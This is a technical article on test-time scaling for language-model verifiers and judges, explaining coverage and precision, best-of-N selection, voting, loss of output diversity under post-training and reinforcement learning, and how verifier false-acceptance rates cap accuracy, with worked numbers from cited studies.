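# Test-time scaling for verifiers and judges: why it needs varied samples and reliable scores

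## What test-time scaling does for a judge, and the two conditions

Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a language model answers, rather than during its training. The extra computation can go toward several attempts at the same question, longer reasoning before one answer, or checks on what the model has written. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) makes this part of the definition. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaling" for the way performance varies with the amount of computation, and performance can fall as that amount grows.

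Developers first used test-time scaling to get better answers to mathematics and programming problems, and they now also apply it to the language models that grade such answers. It can make these graders more accurate, but usually only if the sampled outputs differ in useful ways and something scores them reliably.

In a programming task, the policy is the model that writes the programs. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. Each program is a candidate. Candidates for the same task can differ because the software picks each next word at random, using probabilities the model computes. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. For programs, it can be a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known outputs. For formal proofs, it can be a proof checker.

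Most tasks have no such tool, so a second model does the checking. A judge is a language model used as a verifier. Its prompt contains the task, the candidate and often some criteria, and it usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score. A judgment is one such output, including both the reasoning and the verdict or score. A reward model is trained to score outputs. A scalar reward model returns a single number, while a generative one writes its assessment in words and so differs little from a judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines both reward models and judges as functions that take a question and a response and return a number.

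### More attempts or longer reasoning

In the parallel form of test-time scaling, the policy produces many candidates separately and a rule then chooses among them. Best-of-N keeps the candidate that the verifier scores highest. A majority vote needs no verifier and keeps the answer that most candidates reach. In the sequential form, the model works on a single answer, either by reasoning for longer or by criticising and rewriting its draft. Hariri and colleagues add search over unfinished answers, which uses scores to select the ones to continue. Many practical systems combine these forms.

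An early misconception spoils a single line of reasoning unless the model corrects it later in the same text. Ten separate attempts can survive nine misconceptions, provided that something finds the tenth attempt. Revision also has a cost of its own, because a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the balance as

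Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

where p is the accuracy of the first drafts, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and d the share of right drafts that it ruins. With p = 0.3, r = 0.1 and d = 0.2, revision gains one percentage point. With the same r and d but p = 0.5, it loses five.

### The two factors

For the parallel form the accounting is a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the chooser picks a correct one, given that one exists)

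*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the two factors "coverage" and "precision". Coverage, also called pass@N, rises with varied outputs, and precision rises with reliable scores. The product is exact whenever the chooser must return one of the candidates, because a correct result then requires a correct candidate in the pool. The candidates do not have to be independent for this to hold, as *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out.

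Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time on a certain question and generates ten candidates. If the candidates are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so coverage, the probability that at least one is right, is about 97%. If the ten are copies of one sample, coverage stays at 30% because they are all right or all wrong together. Picking a candidate at random gives a correct answer 30% of the time in both cases, because each candidate has a 30% chance of being right.

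| Ten candidates | Coverage | Result with a random chooser | Result with a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 97% | 30% | 97% |
| Copies of one sample | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The two 30s in the random column have different causes. The independent set has coverage of 0.97, and the random chooser's selection rate on it is about 0.31. The copies have coverage of 0.30 and a selection rate of 1, because if one copy is right, all of them are. A high selection rate alone is therefore not evidence of a good chooser.

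High selection accuracy can be misleading in real systems too. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables by generating four candidates and selecting one. A correct candidate was present in 77.6% of its 263 selection decisions, and the selector chose a correct one in 86.3% of those, which gives 66.9% overall. Random picking did nearly as well, scoring 62.9% overall and about 81% when a correct candidate was present, because most pools consisted mainly of correct answers.

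The 30% in the example also has to be the success rate on a single question, because a benchmark average of 30% can't be used to predict what ten samples will yield. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a policy always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Two samples then give coverage of 50%, but putting the average success rate into the formula gives 75%.

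The two factors can differ widely when measured on the same samples. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of a set of hard mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain among the voting and reward-model methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the split in the case of voting. Coverage is limited only by what the model can produce, whereas a vote succeeds only if the model's most common answer is right. A right answer with a 30% share can win if the wrong answers are scattered, but if a single wrong answer has a 40% share, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Scoring by a model also has a limit, because wrong candidates that the verifier accepts hold accuracy down however many candidates the policy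 generates. Sound tests remove most of the difficulty. On real software issues with test suites, Brown and colleagues raised the share of solved issues from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

Yang and colleagues isolated the second factor by keeping the candidate programs fixed and changing only how the final one was chosen. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 tasks. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct. Choosing by the worked examples in the task statement raised that to 453. Much of the shortfall arose because the judges often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

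Improving one factor can also weaken the other. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) reports tests in which models predicted a particular person's stance on an issue. One method prompted the model for several different answers, each with a probability. With Gemini Flash, coverage rose to 73.2%, more than twice the coverage from asking once. But selecting by the model's own probabilities gave the right stance in only 34.8% of the covered cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four labels. Final accuracy was lower than from asking once.

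### From choosing answers to scaling the judge

Choosing among samples with a trained verifier goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and kept the one their verifier ranked highest, which let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. Their results already showed the need for both varied samples and reliable scores. Longer fine-tuning made the solutions less varied, and accuracy fell beyond 400 samples, which they attributed to wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Five months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the verifier with a majority vote over 40 samples, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%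 on the same kind of problem. In 2025, researchers applied repeated sampling to the judge itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, repeatedly sampled a reward model's assessments. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested both longer reasoning and repeated votes, and Kalra and Tang (2025), in *VERDICT*, released software for combining many judge calls. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, treated verification as a scaling axis in its own right.

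### The same structure one level up

A judge that answers ten times about one candidate is a policy whose outputs are judgments. A vote, an average or a second judge then determines the final judgment. DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model trained by Liu and colleagues, works this way. In each sample, it writes the principles it will grade by, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for every response. The system adds up each response's scores across samples. In a second version, a "meta" reward model rates whether each judgment is sound, and these ratings guide the vote.

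For a judge, the first condition is that its judgments vary. A scalar reward model usually fails this condition because it returns the same number every time it scores the same response, so ten calls give no more information than one. A judge that writes out its reasoning will vary, but variation in the verdict alone is easy to get. Ten coin flips between "accept" and "reject" will include the right verdict with probability 99.9%, so coverage is almost uninformative when only two verdicts are possible. The useful variation is in the reasons for the verdict. For example, the judge might follow a loop to its last step in one sample and try the program on an empty input in another.

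The second condition is that the method of combining judgments should favour the right ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time about a certain program, a majority of nine independent judgments is right about 90% of the time. For a program with a subtle flaw that the judge catches only 30% of the time, the same majority is right about 10% of the time. Nine copies of one judgment would leave accuracy at 70% and 30%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports results consistent with this arithmetic. Voting over one judge's repeated verdicts mainly removed sampling noise, with modest gains on research reports and larger ones on the work of coding agents. Repeated judgments can also share a mistake, which the vote then counts many times.

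The product does not hold exactly for an average, because the mean of ten scores can be a number that no single judgment gave. Both conditions still apply in another form. Errors cancel only if they differ from one another, and the mean is accurate only if the scores scatter around the true value.

Better verdicts improve the choice among candidate programs, but they can't help if every candidate is wrong. Each added layer of judging also needs its own scorer. DeepSeek-GRM uses a meta reward model to score judgments, and that model's errors affect the final score just as a judge's errors affect which program is chosen. The last layer therefore has to rely on scores that people have independent reason to trust.

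### What depends on the judges

Kalra and Tang list four uses for judges: grading AI applications, guarding them while they run, selecting candidates, and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning where rules cannot easily check the output. *FUSE* (2026) adds the selection of synthetic training data. The effect of an error depends on the use. When a judge picks badly for one user, it spoils one answer. Errors in training rewards affect the next model's weights, and errors in grading an evaluation mislead the people deciding whether to release a system.

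Judges matter most where people cannot check the work in full. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "scalable oversight" for assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the same agenda, notes that many approaches to training safe AI rely on humans or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. More computation might let a weaker judge catch errors that it would miss in a single pass.

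The two factors are also hardest to measure in these cases. Computing coverage and how often the chooser picks correctly both require an answer key, and someone who needs a judge because nobody can check the work has no key for that work. They have to measure both factors on tasks with known answers, and then argue that the figures carry over.

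## Testing whether the candidates differ enough

A developer can test the first condition before choosing a verifier, as long as some tasks have known answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) starts with a labelled pilot of 8 to 64 samples per task, each marked right or wrong. The samples should come from the same prompt and settings as the finished system. The developer then plots coverage against the number of candidates N and compares the curve with the one expected if every attempt at every task had a chance of success equal to the policy's average accuracy.

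Checking only the first eight of 32 samples would waste the other 24. Brown and colleagues use all of them. If c of a task's n samples are right, then

coverage at N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups of N samples that contain no right one, and averaging the result over tasks gives one point on the curve. For a task with 2 right samples out of 32, coverage at N = 8 is 44%. Putting the observed rate of 2/32 into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 40%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

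The formula counts a task with no right sample as unsolvable, but a policy that solves a task 1% of the time will produce 32 wrong samples in a row about 72% of the time. The formula also cannot go beyond N = n, so larger N requires a forecast. Iyengar fitted a distribution of task difficulty to 32-sample pilots and predicted coverage up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 3.3 percentage points. A power law fitted to the same pilots was off by 2.6 points, so the simpler method is good enough for coverage alone.

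### Why average accuracy misleads

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Iyengar found 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the problems, and the other 84 make up only 66% of the set, so ten tries already solve most of the problems it can readily solve. When problems vary in difficulty, assuming they are equally hard always overestimates coverage. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises, so problems that are easier than average raise coverage by less than the harder ones lower it.

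Separate samples from one prompt are independent once the task is fixed, so the shortfall arises entirely because solve rates differ between tasks. In the extreme case, a policy only repeats its first sample, so its solve rate is 0 or 1 on every task and coverage never rises. A narrow policy therefore produces the same kind of curve as a set of tasks of uneven difficulty. Reading the incorrect samples helps tell them apart. If a policy gives the same wrong answer 32 times, other approaches may still be worth trying, whereas 32 different wrong answers suggest that the task is too hard for the policy.

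Brown and colleagues, whose 2024 paper made coverage curves a standard tool, found that the curve often fits

log(coverage) ≈ aN^b

with a and b fitted to each model and task. The fit is looser than the scaling laws for training, and it was poor for one set of formal proofs. Iyengar's analysis explains why the gains come so slowly. With equally hard tasks, the unsolved share would shrink exponentially. If the density of solve rates near zero behaves like p^(α−1), it shrinks only in proportion to N^(−α), so with α = 0.5 it takes four times as many samples to halve the unsolved share.

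Small models gained most in relative terms. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny open model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, yet every Pythia model scored zero on a set of programming contest problems, even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training. The difference in scoring may also contribute, because a MATH sample needs only a correct final answer, which can be a lucky guess, while a program has to pass hidden tests. Coverage at large N can therefore overstate a policy's ability when answers are short enough to guess.

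### How post-training narrows the outputs

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then post-train it, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. These stages make single answers much better, but they usually also make repeated answers to the same question more alike.

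Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter family whose developers published the intermediate versions. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. One of their measures turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs. The table gives the change in this average distance as a percentage of the base model's.

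| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Spread retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi score, which estimates how many really different outputs a set contains, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of a possible 16. On school mathematics it fell to 1.3. The Think version learned from the outputs of only two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this probably caused its steep early loss of variety. The comparison cannot prove this, because the Instruct version started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, and then recovered some of it. Switching off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore the variety.

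Part of the loss in variety is harmless, since a model that stops making mistakes also stops making varied mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming benchmark, but 57–64% remained on mathematics and 83% on following instructions. Coverage also reflected the narrowing. On the programming benchmark, Think scored higher than Instruct with one sample (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

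Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has attracted the most study. The policy generates several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that this reward is the same whether the policy uses one correct method or ten. Which methods survive then depends on chance and on how often the policy already uses each one. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 3% of the time. A batch of eight samples will contain 2.4 algebraic solutions on average and 0.24 geometric ones, so algebra receives ten times the reinforcement and its lead grows. Eventually geometry becomes too rare to appear in a batch, and training can no longer reward it.

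*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that RLVR makes a policy's answers less varied even on questions it has never solved. The paper counted the different answers that two models gave over the whole course of training, and compared them with equally many samples from the untrained versions. The trained models also solved fewer training questions in total than plain sampling from the base model did. In standard RLVR, a question gives no training signal when every sample fails, so the loss of variety had spread from easier questions to the hard ones, where new attempts matter most.

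Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to training that continues after it has stopped being useful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, single-sample accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They reason that if one of the eight samples training draws per problem is right, the solve rate is probably around 1/8, so coverage at 256 samples is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise its coverage, but they still narrow the policy. The estimate of 1/8 is rough, since a lucky success can hide a much lower rate. Even allowing for this, they calculate that 97% of the possible benefit to coverage lies in problems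 with no success in eight samples.

### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues (2025) started the dispute by comparing six reinforcement-learning algorithms across several model families. The trained models did better with few samples, but their base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but gives it no new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view with the theoretical argument that an algorithm that learns from its own samples gets no reward from a solution it never samples.

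Critics accept most of the curves but dispute the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) calls the hypothesis "adventurous". *The Invisible Leash* (2025) records the objection that base models win only in fields where they were already well trained, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which training occasionally produced correct solutions the base model had not reached. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a fair test would check whether problems unsolved under a large sampling budget become solvable under the same budget after training.

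Chen and colleagues ran such a test. They took the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples and retried them as training went on. Some became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved, so total coverage fell. Some apparent gains may be luck, because a problem with a true solve rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. Their second result is harder to attribute to luck. When they updated the policy only on problems with no success in eight samples, coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So RLVR can extend what a model solves, but as usually run it tends to lose more problems than it gains. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

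Anyone building a system can leave the theory open and measure how many samples it takes for the base model to overtake the trained one, which may be only a few. With GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, Chen and colleagues' trained model scored higher than its base model on an easier benchmark at four samples (84.6% to 83.8%) but lower at eight (86.6% to 88.2%). On the AIME 2025 competition, the two were tied at 16 samples, and the base model was ahead at 256 (53.3% to 46.7%). A policy chosen for its single-sample accuracy could therefore be the wrong one for best-of-16 if the verifier is good enough to exploit the extra coverage.

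### Which measure to trust

Coverage depends only on how often the policy is right on each task, so it is the same whether the correct candidates are all alike or all different. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show how much coverage can miss in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each method. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate its own shortest correct solution to each problem.

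| | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unique answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Change in entropy of the next word | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Accuracy with one sample | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Coverage at 8 samples | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Coverage at 32 samples | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. With every seed, entropy rose under one method and fell under the other, and the number of unique answers also moved in opposite directions under the two methods. Neither method had consistently higher coverage at 8 and 32 samples, although the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points.

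The raw diversity figures exaggerate the contrast, however. Each problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the less accurate model produces more unique answers by failing more often. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong samples, the gap in unique answers shrank to 2–3%. Among correct solutions, GRPO's wording was still about 15% less varied.

Whether the blind spot matters depends on what happens to the candidates next. If a sound checker will pick one of 32 answers, coverage is the right measure, and extra variety among correct solutions adds nothing. The variety matters more when a search procedure builds on the candidates, or when conditions change and a favoured method stops working. The other measures are mainly useful for explaining a disappointing coverage curve, and each can mislead:

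| Measure | What it captures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether any of N candidates is right | Ignores differences among right candidates |
| Unique answers | Different final results | Rises when accuracy falls |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over words or answers | Can stay high while every solution uses the same method |
| Semantic spread | Distance in meaning between outputs | Counts varied mistakes, and can miss one decisive wrong step |

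Another problem with entropy is that the findings conflict. Rath and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the entropy of the next word, but they cite work on larger models in which GRPO raised it. Nobody has yet isolated the reason for the difference.

Variation in wording is the easiest kind to produce and the least useful. Karouzos and colleagues found that after post-training, Olmo 3 Think used a much wider range of phrases in its stories than the base model (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but the stories varied less in meaning (the score fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

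Differences between candidates are useful only if they affect the result. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri et al., 2026) measures this by scoring each candidate on several components, such as the individual tests a program must pass. Two programs that fail the same tests count as the same, however different their code looks. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai et al., 2026) uses a model to group solutions by approach, then counts the groups among the correct ones. A developer can do a similar check by hand by reading the failures from a pilot of a few dozen tasks and noting whether they share a mistake.

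### What can be done about a narrow policy

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature. This flattens the probabilities from which the software picks each next word, so unlikely words appear more often. Rath and colleagues report that when Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of trained models until their entropy matched the base model's, the gap in coverage narrowed but did not close. The extra randomness affects every word, so it disrupts correct steps as readily as it opens up new approaches. A few temperatures are still worth trying on the pilot, because the test takes very little effort.

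Changing the prompt can also make candidates differ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference*, added a random sentence to each prompt before sampling ten programs from GPT-3.5-turbo. Coverage rose from 20.5% to 31.5% when the sentence described a role such as "mentor", to 30.5% when it gave an instruction about coding style, and to 31.0% when it came from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". The instructions made the programs least alike by most of the text measures but gave the smallest gain, so lower similarity is a poor guide to how much coverage will improve. The gain from a nonsense poem suggests that much of the benefit came from disrupting the model's tendency to repeat similar programs. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

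Wu and colleagues coordinate the attempts with a planner that writes four short outlines in one pass, each with a different approach. A second model turns each outline into a full solution. If each of four attempts succeeds 25% of the time, independent attempts give coverage of 68%, but attempts that succeed in entirely different cases would give 100%. The measured gains were smaller. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, coverage at 64 samples rose by up to 6.7 points on five mathematics benchmarks, and by up to 13.4 points with a planner trained to maximise coverage. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best gains were half as large.

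In that work, base models made better planners because reasoning models tended to settle on one strategy and start solving. More than four to eight outlines per plan brought no reliable benefit, and the solver followed its outline only about 70% of the time. Planning can also lower the quality of each attempt. With one pairing of untrained planner and solver, single-sample accuracy fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, while coverage at 64 samples rose by only 1.1 points.

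Developers who control the training can prevent some of the loss, most simply by stopping earlier. In Chen and colleagues' tests of one RLVR variant, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised coverage at 256 samples on one benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4%, compared with 80.9% for the base model. It also lowered single-sample accuracy by about three points. Their proposed method, which skips problems the policy already solves, matched or beat the base model's coverage at 256 samples on all four benchmarks. Lochab and colleagues change the reward so that rarer correct solutions count for more, and report gains of up to ten points in coverage at 64 samples on the AIME 2024 competition. Song and colleagues give a bonus for answers the policy has seldom tried. The bonus alone improved results mainly on the training questions, and the gains carried over reliably to new questions only when they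 also penalised overused answers.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues train a policy to write three answers in a row and reward it for the best of them under many different weightings of the score's components, which encourages the three to have different strengths. On questions that require several reading steps, the average best score among 30 candidates was 0.832, compared with 0.728 after GRPO. In a maze task, the GRPO policy's candidates varied so little that its best score was 0.432 with either three or 30 of them, while the new method reached 0.593. But the untrained base model, sampled 30 times, scored 0.714, higher than every trained version, which is a good reason to include the base model in any pilot. The method also lowers single-sample accuracy on programming problems, and it helps little when the same answer scores best on every component.

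The last remedy is to mix candidates from two or more models, which helps if the models fail on different tasks, but mostly they fail on the same ones. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems correlate at 0.80, and that there are 38 problems that each model solves less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent. A second model is worth adding only if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails after all its samples. The pilot can show this if both models attempt the same tasks, but the second model's average accuracy can't.

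Even a very large mixture of systems can fail on the same problems. Iyengar looked at 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The systems differ in their underlying models, tools and prompts, yet none had resolved 26 of the issues. Fewer than 5% of the systems had resolved 67 of the issues, including those 26.

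## Testing whether the verifier can pick the right candidate

The labelled pilot that measures coverage can also test the second condition. The developer only has to run the verifier on the same samples and record its verdicts or scores. If the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, the pilot gives two rates. The true acceptance rate, τ, is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong candidates it accepts.

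### The ceiling on success

Suppose the system draws N independent candidates for a task and submits one at random from those that the verifier accepts. If the policy is right with probability p, then a candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The verifier accepts a candidate of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p), so it accepts at least one of the N with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

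S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that this is exact, and that success never falls as N grows. Success rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling, but cannot exceed it however many samples are drawn. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27, s is 0.41 and the ceiling is 66%.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
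| 100 | almost 100% | 66% |

Going from ten candidates to a hundred adds less than half a point. With a single candidate, the verifier lowers the score by three points because it sometimes rejects a correct answer when the system has nothing else to submit.

The ceiling can also be written p / (p + (1 − p)f/τ), so it depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/τ. Halving both rates leaves the ceiling at 66% but doubles the number of samples needed to approach it. A verifier that never accepts a wrong candidate, such as a sound proof checker, has a ceiling of 100% however many correct candidates it rejects. The ceiling also depends heavily on p. On a harder task with p = 0.03, the same verifier has a ceiling of 12%, even though coverage at 100 samples is 95%, because the wrong candidates it accepts far outnumber the correct ones.

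Some systems sample one candidate at a time and stop at the first one accepted. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that this takes 1/s draws on average, or 2.4 in the example. Their expression for the remaining error implies that the gain over one unchecked sample is

p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s

A verifier that accepts right and wrong candidates equally often therefore adds nothing. The difference τ − f, known as Youden's index, commonly summarizes a yes-or-no test, but two verifiers with the same index can have very different ceilings. A verifier with τ = 0.7 and f = 0 has the same index as the one in the example, yet its ceiling is 100%, though it needs about twice as many draws.

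False acceptances matter little when there are few samples. Iyengar shows that with N samples and a false acceptance rate of f, they lower accuracy by at most N × f compared with a verifier that has the same true acceptance rate and no false acceptances. With 20 samples and f = 0.1%, the loss is at most two percentage points.

As with coverage, a forecast for a whole benchmark has to apply the formula to each task separately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found that both acceptance rates of a pool of eight judges varied with question difficulty, so forecasts that used one pair of rates for all questions were biased.

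### Best-of-N depends on the highest scores

With enough candidates, at least one will get the judge's top score, so best-of-N will submit a candidate with that score. Iyengar proves that the success rate then converges to the share of top-scored candidates that are correct, so the judge's accuracy at lower scores stops mattering.

Suppose a judge gives a 10 to 10% of candidates, and 60% of those are correct. It gives a 9 to another 20%, of which 80% are correct. About 11% of the remaining candidates are correct, so the policy's overall accuracy is 30%. This judge separates good candidates from bad ones well, but it scores a few wrong answers above most right ones. Best-of-N picks a correct answer 60% of the time with five candidates and 65% with ten. Its accuracy then falls to 62% with 20 and 60% with 50, because larger samples are more likely to include a 10, which best-of-N picks over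 the more reliable 9s.

The highest-scoring candidate can be better or worse than the average accepted one, depending on the task. Iyengar compared two ways of choosing an answer: taking the one with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers, and choosing at random among those that judges accepted. On competition mathematics, the combined score picked a correct answer 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for choosing at random among accepted answers. On GPQA, the combined score was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% obtained with a single judge call per candidate.

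### Weak and strong policies fool a verifier in different ways

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured precision ceilings on real programs. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended tests. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

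Weaker models had a lower limit on the accuracy they could reach through more sampling. For several of them, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling could have let them match GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong submission does harm. A correct program scored 1, an accepted but wrong program incurred a fixed penalty, and submitting nothing scored 0. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. With a penalty of c, submitting raises the expected score only when precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4. Attempts beyond the first few go mainly to tasks that have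 not yet produced an accepted program. These tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar repeated the analysis in 2026 on the programs Stroebl and colleagues released, and reported what looks like the opposite pattern. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the false acceptance rate rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.97 on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+.

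The two results are consistent because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, with the two false acceptance rates above. Every correct program passes, because the extended tests include the original ones.

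| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong but accepted | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's incorrect programs pass the tests far more often, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable. The last row helps a user decide whether to trust an accepted program, while the row above it helps a developer predict results on harder tasks, where even a strong model is usually wrong.

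Iyengar found that, for verifiers that return a score, the rise in false acceptances was a calibration problem. The test used 19 reward models to score answers to mathematics problems from two sizes of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers than of the 8-billion-parameter model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would give. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores, right and wrong alike, and a higher threshold cancelled the shift. A fixed test suite only passes or fails a program, so there is no threshold to raise, and the remedy is to write more tests. The choice of threshold also depends on the number of samples, which the section on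 dividing a budget covers.

### How task difficulty and the policy affect a judge

Judges show both kinds of dependence. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each judge wrote out its reasoning, then marked the answer correct or incorrect.

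Harder problems mainly lowered the true acceptance rate, while the false acceptance rate showed no clear trend. The judges' written reasoning suggests this is because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct candidate. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. Hard tasks are therefore difficult for best-of-N both because correct candidates are rare and because the judge is less likely to recognise them.

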